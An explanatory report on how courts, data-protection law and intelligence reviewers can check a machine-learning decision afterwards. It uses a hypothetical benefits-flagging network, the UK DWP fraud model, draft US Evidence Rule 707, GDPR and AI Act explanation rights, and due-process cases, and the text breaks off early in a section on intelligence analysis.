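# Checking a machine-learning decision after the fact in law and intelligence

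## What is being checked, and why a learned model is hard to review

Machine-learning systems contribute to decisions that someone else may later have to defend or overturn. A court may hear an appeal from someone whose benefits claim was flagged as suspicious by a computer. An intelligence reviewer may have to decide whether an assessment that relied on a model's output should stand. In both cases, the output already exists, and the reviewer, who usually did not help build the system, must decide whether to rely on that output. Checking a machine-learning decision after the fact means gathering evidence that could settle this question. It is harder than reviewing ordinary software because no person wrote the rule that the system applied.

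### From input to output

Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. A *learned model* is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called *weights*, that are fitted to data. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) defines a model mathematically as a function from inputs to outputs, with parameters (the weights) learned from training data. Developers typically begin with arbitrary weights, run the model on past cases with known answers, measure its error, and have the computer adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. They repeat this many times before using the model on new cases.

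A *classifier* is a model that sorts inputs into categories. A simple one multiplies each fact about a case by a weight, adds the results, converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and compares that number with a threshold. A *neural network* arranges many small calculations like these in layers, with the results of one layer becoming the inputs of the next. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a classifier on requests for advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first payment of the Universal Credit benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of how the tool works, the model uses claim data to estimate the probability of fraud. Requests that score above a threshold go to staff for review, according to the legal magazine Counsel, and a person decides whether to pay.

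A *language model* is also a function with fitted weights, but its output is text. It breaks the text it receives into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. If an official asks a language model whether a claim looks suspicious and why, the model produces both the verdict and the reasons one token at a time.

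### One flagged claim

A hypothetical benefits agency has a written procedure for flagging claims. The procedure takes the income gap, which is the claimant's recorded income minus their declared income, and adds any undeclared savings. It flags the claim if the total exceeds 10, with all amounts in thousands of euros. Nationality must play no part. The agency flags claims with a network trained on past cases instead of programming this formula.

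A year later, a reviewer opens the file on one flagged claim. Recorded income is 21, declared income is 14, and undeclared savings are 5. The income gap of 7 plus the savings makes 12, and the procedure requires a flag. The network's decision matches that result, but the reviewer still needs to know whether the network reached it by following the procedure.

Reading the source code of a machine-learning system is of little help to a reviewer. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) explains that the code shows the method of learning but not the rule that the method extracted from the data. The paper adds that expert readers miss a lot even in ordinary programs. The Heartbleed security flaw, for example, remained for two years in code that anyone was free to inspect.

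The rule must be in the weights, then, and in a sense it is. Suppose the agency's network were absurdly small, with two internal units. Write *g* for the income gap, *s* for undeclared savings, and *n* for nationality, with 1 for a foreign claimant and 0 for a national. The units compute

A = max(0, *g* + *s* + 3*n*)  and  B = max(0, 3*n*),

and the network flags the claim when A − B exceeds 10. A reviewer who scans these weights sees nationality come in twice, with a weight of 3 each time, which looks damning. Yet the two 3s cancel. Whenever *g* + *s* is zero or more, A − B is exactly *g* + *s*, and when it is negative the network never flags. Nationality makes no difference to any flag.

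Changing the 3 in B to a 2 makes A − B equal to *g* + *s* + 1 for a foreign claimant, so a foreigner with a total of 9.5 gets a flag and a national with the same total does not. This one-digit change breaks the procedure in a network that previously obeyed it, and a reviewer can find the digit only by working through the arithmetic. Real networks have thousands to many billions of weights.

Removing nationality from the inputs would not settle the matter either, because other facts can stand in for nationality. Kroll and colleagues give the example of postcodes, which may indicate race as well as local differences that a lender can legitimately consider.

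### Four questions inside one word

If the agency assures the reviewer that its system is "validated", the assurance could answer any of these questions:

- Did the stated model, run on the stated input, produce this output? This property is *computational integrity*.
- Did the model follow the *intended procedure*, the rule or sequence of steps that those responsible say it should follow?
- How often is it right in cases like this one? Measuring that is *validation* in the strict sense.
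- Is the explanation on file the real one? The degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output is its *faithfulness*.

The agency might prove beyond doubt that its archived network turned this record into this flag, but the proof would be just as valid if that network were the one with the 2 in it. There is still a case for checking computational integrity first. As Kroll and colleagues put it, there is no use in verifying an algorithm's properties if nobody can establish which algorithm made the decision.

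High accuracy doesn't show that a network follows the right procedure either. The faulty network might agree with the formula on 9,900 of 10,000 claims, or 99 percent. All 100 errors would be on claims by foreign claimants with totals above 9 and no higher than 10. Either network would correctly flag the claim under review, which has a total of 12.

A decision can also be wrong because an agency applies its procedure correctly to false facts. If the recorded income of 21 belongs to another person with the same name, the formula still gives 12, but the flag is a mistake. This also happens without machine learning. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not 'adequately consider' impact* reports a finding by the UK's National Audit Office on 23,000 families who wrongly lost child benefit in a crackdown that relied on data falsely showing they had emigrated.

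An explanation can be true of a claim without showing why the network flagged it. The agency's letter to the claimant might correctly cite an "income gap and undeclared savings above the limit". But the writer may have only recalculated the figures, and the letter would be the same if the network had flagged every foreign claimant. A faithful explanation, one that gives the network's actual reasons, can also reflect badly on the agency if it shows that nationality made the difference.

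The DWP model shows how these answers can differ in practice. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering the year to March 2025, found that the model was 2.9 times as effective as a random sample at identifying fraudulent requests. This figure measures average accuracy, and the results varied between groups. Here, a referral to staff is "correct" if a member of staff then refused the payment. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but their referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be referred as UK nationals, and their referrals were correct about equally often (a ratio of 0.97).

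The IMA, the body that monitors EU citizens' rights in the UK, looked at whether the model uses nationality and published its view in August 2026 (*DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*). After a site visit and a look at classified material, it was assured that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model". This is compatible with the 2.27 figure. If nationality is not an input, the gap comes from other features of the claims that tend to go with nationality. Those features may be real signs of fraud or stand-ins for nationality. Neither document lets an outsider tell which, or shows why the model referred any particular person.

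### What the reviewer may hold

What a reviewer can check depends on what they can access. Auditors distinguish between black-box access (queries only), white-box access (the weights) and degrees of grey-box access in between, but they draw the lines in different places. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) puts training data and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) counts training data as part of white-box access. Because the terms vary, it is safer for a reviewer to request specific items, such as the weights or the training data, by name.

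A reviewer who has only the output for the invented claim can redo the sum, get 12, and conclude that the flag agrees with the procedure, but this teaches them nothing about the network.

Queries let reviewers submit claims of their own choosing. They might resubmit the file with only the nationality changed, but this would not reveal the fault, because the faulty network computes 13 for a foreigner and 12 for a national, and flags both. To catch it, they would have to try totals just under 10, and nothing in the file suggests doing so. More generally, Kroll and colleagues point out that a tester can try only a small share of the possible inputs and cannot be certain about the rest. Even so, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access should be the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited.

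A year later, that system may no longer exist. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a provider can update or retire a model without notice between the incident and the investigation, leaving the reviewer to examine its successor. They want "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the exact version and settings that produced it. The concern is practical at DWP, which decided to retrain its model in response to its own fairness figures.

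If the agency kept the weights, the reviewer can rerun the old network and inspect A and B as well as the flag. That is enough for a network with two units. For large models, Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the techniques for examining internals as sources of clues that are often approximate and hard for a second investigator to reproduce. The training data would show whether past caseworkers had flagged foreigners more readily, which is one way a stray weight on nationality could arise. It would not show what the network learned from that pattern.

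Only logs can record which input the network received and which version ran when the decision was made. They exist only if somebody arranged to keep them. Kroll and colleagues point out that logs are ordinary files, so anyone with access can rewrite them to show events that never occurred.

Logs also matter for replay. Shen argues that a learned model is in effect deterministic, since anyone can run it again on the same input and get the same output, provided that the input includes any random numbers the model uses. That is right in principle, but it works only if the record is complete. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list what a replay may depend on, including the preprocessing, the settings, the random seed and any documents the system looked up at the time. If any of these is missing, the rerun may give a different result, and a reviewer would have no way to know which one to believe.

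Outsiders often get very little of this. In its public record, DWP withheld the Advances model's version, architecture and training data description, citing an exemption in freedom-of-information law. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent two years pursuing the training data, model file and code of a system that scored welfare recipients in a European city. Amsterdam, by contrast, immediately handed over all the code and documents Lighthouse Reports requested for a fraud-detection system there. The city was confident that it had designed a fair system, but the pilot failed.

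When a model refers cases to staff, a reviewer has to examine both the model's flag and what the person did with it. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records a minister's answer of October 2026 that DWP does not use machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That is consistent with its use of the Advances model, which refers requests to an employee who decides on payment. The following month, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a trial of a model that picks existing claims for review, again with staff making the decisions. What the employee did may not explain why the model flagged the case. DWP does not show its staff the Advances model's risk rating or tell them that a model generated the referral. That should stop them from simply deferring to the score, but it also means that their notes cannot explain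 it.

### When nobody wrote the rule down

The invented agency's procedure fits on one line, so a reviewer can work out by hand what the answer should have been. An agency with such a simple procedure would hardly need a network. Machine learning is useful where people cannot write the rule. DWP, for example, has no formula for a fraudulent request, so it trains its model on how past requests turned out.

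Engineers call a statement of what a program must do its *specification*. Kroll and colleagues describe it as a set of invariants, facts about the program's behaviour that hold whatever the input. Given a precise specification, a reviewer can check whether the software meets it. When a rule is learned, the designer never specified it, so reviewers have nothing to verify it against directly. Policymakers must first decide which properties they want reviewers to look for. One such property is "Changing the nationality must never change the flag." "Flag the fraudulent claims" would qualify only if someone could define fraud for every claim that might come in. Statutes seldom provide a precise specification, since legislators often leave them vague on purpose.

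The training examples are a poor substitute for a specification. They give answers only for the cases they contain, and many different rules can match all of those answers but decide the next claim differently. They also record what officials did, which may not be what they should have done. Kroll and colleagues cite a hospital whose program for sorting medical school applicants was based on earlier decisions that disfavoured women and racial minorities. If the benefits agency's caseworkers used to be harder on foreigners, a network that reproduces their decisions perfectly will violate the written procedure.

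Shen advises specifying, in terms a computer can evaluate, how a model should behave, and then collecting evidence about its behaviour. On this view, being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trusting it, while insight into its workings is neither. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* takes the opposite side. Part of the disagreement is about what a procedure requires. Shen is concerned with how a model will behave, and by that standard the network with two matching 3s complies. But the network reads the claimant's nationality and uses it in both of its calculations. An agency that meant "the system must not process nationality at all" would have to call that a breach. Querying the network could not reveal the breach, because its flags match those of a plain sum of *g* and *s* on every possible claim. Before anyone can say whether the model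 followed the procedure, the agency has to say whether "no part" applies to the flags or to the steps that produce them.

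## What courts and data-protection law ask for

An agency can choose its own procedure, but the law determines what it owes to someone who challenges the result. Rules of evidence govern what a court may hear. Data-protection law gives rights to the people whose data a system processes, and constitutional due process limits what a government may do to someone because of a score. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with human experts and officials in mind.

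### Expert evidence in American courts

In US federal courts, ordinary witnesses mostly testify to what they saw or heard, while expert witnesses may give opinions. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence controls expert opinions. The party offering the expert, called the proponent, must persuade the judge that four things are more likely than not true:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury, or the judge if there is no jury;
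- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

The phrase "more likely than not" was added to the rule only in 2023. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the body of judges, lawyers and academics that drafts changes to these rules, many courts had been leaving the four requirements for the jury to consider when deciding how much weight to give the evidence. The amendment clarified that the judge must first decide whether the requirements are met.

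The judge's role as gatekeeper of expert testimony comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The Supreme Court told judges to examine whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid. It suggested they consider whether the technique can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the relevant field generally accepts it. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court added that a judge may reject an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the gatekeeping duty to technical and experience-based experts and stressed that the *Daubert* factors are flexible.

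None of these factors requires anyone to know why a technique works. Statisticians can measure a device's error rate without examining how it works inside. This matters less when experts reach the conclusion themselves, because the opposing lawyer can ask them in front of the jury how they got there from the data. An expert who relied on a learned model can explain how they chose and ran it, but may not be able to explain why it produced a particular output.

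### Machine output without an expert

If an expert relies on a model, Rule 702 applies to the expert's testimony. A party may instead offer the output through someone who only "pressed the button", in the committee's phrase, such as an officer who ran an image through a face-recognition program and printed the match. That officer gives no expert opinion, so it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies.

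Other rules set a lower bar. Rule 902(13) lets a party authenticate computer output with a written certificate, but authentication only establishes that the output is what the party says it is. Rule 901(b)(9) calls for evidence that a process "produces an accurate result", but the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it does, even if the judge is not persuaded.

At the committee's May 2026 meeting, Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, and Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the gap with Cellebrite, a tool police use on phones. If Cellebrite only copies a phone's contents, an expert may be unnecessary. But software can also analyse the copied data and infer who the owner's key contacts are, a conclusion an analyst would normally have to defend. Roth said that under current law a judge could admit this conclusion through a lay witness without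 Rule 702 scrutiny.

### From the 2025 text to the 2026 redraft

In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended publishing a new Rule 707 for comment, and the draft was published that August. Under the draft, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if the same content would fall under that rule coming from a witness. The output of "simple scientific instruments" would be exempt.

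The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad because it could cover emails and faxes, and some found the exemption for simple instruments vague. They also disagreed about whether AI output should ever be admitted without an expert to vouch for it.

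The committee's reporter, the Fordham law professor Daniel Capra, responded with three versions. The first required an expert to establish reliability before the judge. The second required an expert both before the judge and at trial, where the opponent could cross-examine them. Members preferred the third, which "ordinarily" requires the proponent to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but lets the judge rely on other proof in "exceptional circumstances."

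The redraft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated evidence". Following a 2020 statute, it defines the term as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. It also writes the four requirements into Rule 707 itself, requires the proponent to give the other side reasonable notice, and drops the exemption for simple instruments. The rule still does not apply to facts that a court may accept without proof, such as Capra's example of a distance taken from Google Maps.

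Roth read the word "provide" as allowing the expert to submit an affidavit, a sworn written statement, at the admissibility stage. Once the judge admits the output, the proponent could present it to the jury without an expert. The draft committee note, the official commentary on a rule, acknowledges that the opponent may then find it harder to attack the output's weight. It suggests telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it.

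### When nobody can explain the output

The note addresses systems whose results nobody can explain, which it attributes to a machine that "has developed the ability to program itself". That phrase loosely describes learning and, read literally, could fit any learned model. The note says that if nobody can explain the process, the judge should "in most cases" find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable.

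According to the next lines, a proponent can overcome this problem by showing "through an expert how the machine got trained" and by establishing, for example with validation studies, that the process has a low error rate. The words "through an expert" are recent and do not appear in the version that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) reported in December 2025.

Under this concession, the party does not have to explain the result but must still produce an expert. Elsewhere, the rule and the note allow a party to do without an expert if it has other strong proof, such as "convincing validation tests" and objective studies. It is unclear what happens to a party that has studies but neither an expert nor an explanation. Under the rule's text, it might still succeed in exceptional circumstances, but the note's passage on unexplained systems suggests it would not.

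An account of how a model was trained also does not reveal the rule it learned. Kroll and colleagues made the same point about source code. Suppose the benefits agency from the previous section wanted to use its network's output in an American court. Its expert could describe the past cases used in training and report that the network agreed with the written procedure on 9,900 of 10,000 test claims. Both statements would be true even of the faulty network that adds 1 to every foreign claimant's total.

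The note does give a judge the means to press further. It expects the judge to consider, among other things:

- whether the inputs are sufficient, including whether the training data represent the population involved in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case;
- what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output;
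- whether bodies independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opponent have access to it;
- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the process works, comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose.

Similar circumstances matter most for the faulty network because its 1 percent error rate is an average, and all of its errors fall on foreign claimants with totals near the limit. An opponent who asked about that group would discredit the agency's evidence, but would first need access to the system or a reason to suspect that nationality mattered. The note also does not specify how low an error rate must be, a question already raised in litigation over DNA-matching software.

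Records and access serve a different purpose, which is to help show that this network produced this flag. A judge seeks that evidence by asking whether the agency can reproduce the output. If the agency has overwritten the weights, a good error rate for the current version is weak evidence about the old one.

### Objections from both sides

The US Department of Justice doubts there is a problem to solve. In a letter covered in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, it argued that the rule "would serve little purpose" because existing rules cover AI evidence. Its representative told the committee in May that judges can already demand experts under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence. Owens replied that federal defenders are already seeing such evidence in their cases. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association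 also said such evidence is appearing now, especially in criminal cases.

There is little evidence of how often parties offer machine output without an expert. Testimony collected in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) reported finding no case in which a party had offered a generative AI system's conclusions that way. That search would not count older kinds of model, such as facial recognition. It could also miss unchallenged printouts, which seldom lead to a written ruling.

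Other opponents share the committee's worry but think the rule would make matters worse. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the 2025 text would encourage parties to bring unreliable evidence to trial. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), a commentary from the University of Minnesota's law journals, objected that the rule treats machines as replacements for human witnesses. The Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants a right to confront the witnesses against them, and a defence lawyer can question a sketch artist in front of the jury but not a program that draws a face.

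The redraft partly meets this criticism by making an expert the normal route to admission. It does not restore cross-examination at trial, which only Capra's strictest version would have guaranteed. Roth argued in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* that American evidence law relies heavily on cross-examination and offers too few other ways to test information whose flaws questioning cannot expose, whether it comes from a machine, an animal or an absent speaker.

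Supporters of proposed FRE 707 argue that AI output often does an expert's job. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule for this reason in *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* and said that such output must meet *Daubert*-level standards. Some commenters wanted requirements written specifically for machines instead of Rule 702's language about human experts. Capra rejected that because experts often rely on AI themselves, so the same output would face different standards depending on whether an expert testified.

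LexBlog's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) reports concern that the need for technical experts would favour wealthy litigants, and that parties would use the rule to cause delay. The New York City Bar proposed working through discovery, the parties' pre-trial exchange of information. That would help an opponent obtain material to test, though disclosure alone does not require a judge to find the output reliable. Disclosure could also expose developers' secrets. Mark Abramowitz, a lawyer who testified at an Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules hearing on 29 January 2026, asked whether AI developers would have to hand over training materials or source code.

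### Treating AI output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School would close the gap without the expert rules, by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies, but the present definition covers only statements by people. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), nothing in the current rules squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit, although the hearsay rule would apply if the officer's neighbour had named the defendant.

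The committee had set hearsay aside because its remedy is cross-examination, which is impossible with an AI system. Bellin answers that the hearsay framework not only excludes statements but also has a developed set of exceptions for identifying those a court should admit. Existing exceptions cover routine business records, for instance, and statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness.

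Exclusion by default would stop the officer's ChatGPT testimony at once, without competing experts. The benefits agency's flag is a harder case because an agency that flags claims every day might present the flag as a routine record. The business-records exception rests on the idea that organisations have reasons to keep accurate records and habits of doing so. But a network that adds 1 for foreigners does so every time, so a judge would need to examine the method as well as the routine, which leads back to the questions in Rule 702.

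### Where Rule 707 stands

Rule 707 is not law. In May 2026 the committee agreed that its redraft would need a new round of public comment, and chose to consult technical experts and practising lawyers before deciding whether to publish it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that no version could take effect for more than three years. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from Lawyers for Civil Justice, described the autumn symposium as a chance to decide whether the AI rules are needed.

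The committee met in Boston on 15 October. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, which a separate draft rule on authenticity covers. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. No formal decision to abandon Rule 707 has been confirmed. For now, a federal judge who is presented with AI output without an expert must apply the existing rules, and can use the draft note at most as a guide to what they might ask.

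### The right to an explanation in EU law

In the European Union, a person can demand an explanation outside a lawsuit. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation what it does with their personal data. For certain automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) also gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

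These are the decisions covered by Article 22, which rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A decision may still be covered when an employee is involved. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If staff at the benefits agency approve nearly every flag without examining the claim, the flag may count as the decision. If they investigate and decide for themselves, the agency has a better argument that Article 22 does not apply.

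The leading ruling on what the explanation must contain is Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, of 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked how the assessment worked, and the Austrian data-protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain it. When a dispute followed over whether Dun & Bradstreet had complied, a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

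The Court held that CK could require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and must let the person understand which of their data the system used and how. The Court tied this to people's right under Article 22(3) to express their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do effectively without understanding it.

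Disclosing a complex formula, such as an algorithm, does not satisfy the duty by itself. Neither does a detailed description of every step, because a lay person could not follow it. Disclosure alone can mislead. A claimant who received the weights of the sound version of the agency's network might mistake its two 3s, which cancel each other out, for a penalty on foreigners.

### What a counterfactual would tell the claimant

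The Court suggested that the Vienna judges might accept information about how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. Producing one takes simple arithmetic for a small network and a computer search for larger models.

The claim in the file has an income gap of 7 and undeclared savings of 5, in thousands of euros. Suppose the claimant is foreign. Under the sound network, savings of 3 would have brought the total down to 10 and avoided the flag. The faulty network adds 1, so savings would have had to fall to 2. A claimant who knew the written procedure and was told the figure 2 could work out that something was wrong, since 7 plus 2 is only 9.

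Such information helps only if it comes from the network. An official who recalculates the answer from the written procedure will write "3" in a letter that is clear and concise but false about the system that made the decision. The choice of counterfactual matters too. The statement that a change of nationality would not have altered this flag is true of either network, so it does not distinguish them.

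The words "actually applied" therefore rule out a justification that someone composed afterwards, however plausible. But the judgment doesn't give a technical test for whether an explanation matches the model, and the person who receives the letter can seldom check.

### Trade secrets and who gets to look

Companies often resist explaining a decision by saying that the explanation would reveal trade secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice ruled that a company making this claim must give the allegedly protected information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice also found an Austrian provision incompatible with the GDPR because it excluded access, as a general rule, whenever access would endanger a business secret.

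This gives the material to someone who can compare it with the explanation. But the Court asked that body to balance interests and did not order an audit of the model. Data-protection authorities have separate powers under Article 58 of the GDPR to demand information and carry out audits. Whether they could find the stray 2 in a real network depends on their staff and the techniques available to them.

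### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list in Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, so it could well cover the agency's network.

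This right applies even when an employee makes the final decision, but it requires less detail about the model. The agency might explain that the network referred the claim, that an employee checked the bank records, and that undisclosed savings led to the refusal. That would describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision without revealing how the network arrived at the flag. The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation using the system, which may have bought it from a supplier and never held the weights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it supplements the GDPR.

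The Act's general application date, which covers Article 86, was 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission's Digital Omnibus package proposed postponing the Act's main high-risk rules, which could delay them until as late as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list. Article 86 is outside the chapter covered by the proposed delay, but it depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system. A person relying on Article 86 therefore needs to check the amended Act's dates for both the article and the classification rules.

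The same high-risk chapter requires systems to log events automatically. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An agency could therefore have lawfully deleted the logs by the time a reviewer opens the file a year later.

### What American due process has required

The US Constitution forbids the government from depriving people of life, liberty or property without due process of law. To decide how much process is due, courts often use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. They weigh the person's interest, the government's interest, and the risk of error along with the value of extra safeguards. Courts reached different results in two cases about secret scoring systems.

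In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely an offender is to reoffend. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected to a drive-by shooting. COMPAS rated him high risk, the sentencing judge mentioned the score, and Loomis received six years in prison followed by supervision. He argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the developer kept the scoring method secret.

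The court rejected the argument, reasoning that the score drew on public records and on Loomis's own answers, which he could check, and that the judge knew no more about the method than Loomis did. Checking the inputs protects a defendant against false ones but not against a wrong weight, since a person can confirm every answer on the form without learning how the program weighted them.

The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. Judges may not use the score to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing a score must warn that the method is secret, that the score rests on group data, that some studies have raised questions about how it classifies minority offenders, and that Wisconsin had not yet completed a validation study on its own population. In a concurring opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson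 wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. In 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

The Houston Independent School District used a statistical system called EVAAS to estimate each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its methods secret, and the district did not check the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' procedural due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to ensure that their scores were correctly calculated.

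The judge did not order SAS to reveal its secrets, writing that if a public body's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secrets intact. The teachers lost their separate claim that using EVAAS was irrational, because a public employer may rely on an imprecise measure as long as the policy has a rational basis. The case settled before trial, and the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores could not be verified.

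The cases do not directly conflict. In Houston, a low score could itself be the ground for dismissal, whereas the Wisconsin court treated the COMPAS score as one of several considerations. Neither is a nationwide precedent. *Loomis* binds Wisconsin's courts, and the Houston decision was a trial court's ruling that the claim could proceed.

### How the duties answer the four questions

The duties share the language of reliability and explanation but overlap less than that language suggests. The table compares each duty with the four questions a reviewer might ask about a decision.

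| Duty | Did this model produce this output? | Did it follow the intended procedure? | How often is it right? | Is the explanation faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 702 and draft Rule 707 | Partly: the draft note asks about records and reproducibility | Partly: the method and its application must be reliable, but error rates may stand in for an explanation | Yes, in conditions like those of the case | An expert ordinarily explains, with no set test of faithfulness |
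| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Assumed | It reveals the procedure applied, for comparison with the intended one | No | Yes: the explanation must give what was "actually applied" |
| AI Act Article 86 | Assumed | Only as far as the "main elements" show it | No | The explanation must be "clear and meaningful", with no set test |
| Due process in *Loomis* | No | No | Only through warnings to the judge | No |
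| Due process in the Houston case | Yes: teachers need a way to verify the calculation | No | No | No |

The second question gets the weakest answers. Rule 702 comes close to answering it, since a judge must find that a method was reliably applied, but a method can be reliable without being the one the agency promised to use. The GDPR also comes close. If the agency had the faulty network and explained it honestly, the foreign claimant would learn from its letter that the system adds 1,000 euros to the total because of nationality. That letter would satisfy Article 15(1)(h) and also prove that the agency had broken its own procedure. The claimant would still have to compare the explanation with the procedure and bring the challenge.

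## What intelligence analysis asks for

A person who loses a benefit usually gets a letter and can contest the decision, but the subject of an intelligence assessment seldom learns that it exists. The agencies do most of the checking, along with a few outsiders whom they clear to see secrets. The main American standards do not mention AI.

### How analysts build a judgment and who reviews it

An intelligence judgment usually begins with a question from a government, such as whether a neighbouring state is building a missile. Agencies collect material that might answer it, including intercepted messages, satellite images and informants' reports. Analysts combine this with public information and write an assessment for officials or ministers. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) explains that AI can be used during collection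 or assessment. An analyst may therefore work from a model's output without having run the model or even knowing that one was used.

American and British standards for intelligence analysis both grew out of mistakes about Iraq. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), a report written by a US government analyst at Harvard's Belfer Center, traces the American standards to a faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. In Britain, the Butler Review of 2004 found that several key prewar judgments did not reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them.

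The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the American standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysis must be objective, politically independent, timely and informed by all available sources, and it must meet nine "tradecraft" standards. Each agency evaluates its own reports against these standards. ODNI also reviews reports across the agencies and sends its findings to Congress. An analyst who suspects bias or political pressure can complain to an ombuds, normally after trying their own agency's procedures.

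Unlike a court case, intelligence analysis has no opposing lawyer with a reason to look for flaws, so Directive 203 directs analysts to set out rival explanations themselves. Reports often describe a secret source, including details such as its access and possible motives, without naming it. A court can dismiss a case for lack of evidence, but under Directive 203 analysts should not avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

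Analysts may also never find out whether an assessment was right. If it leads a government to block a sale, for example, what the buyer wanted the goods for may never become known. This is a particular problem for a learned model, because measuring its error rate requires cases with known answers.

### A model's verdict on a shipment

A hypothetical agency uses a classifier to screen cargo records. The classifier flags a shipment containing a filament-winding machine, which wraps carbon fibre around a form and can make either rocket-motor casings or gas cylinders. A language model then drafts two sentences for the analyst: "The shipment is very likely weapons-related. The buyer is a front company for the missile programme." Five of the nine tradecraft standards apply directly to this draft.

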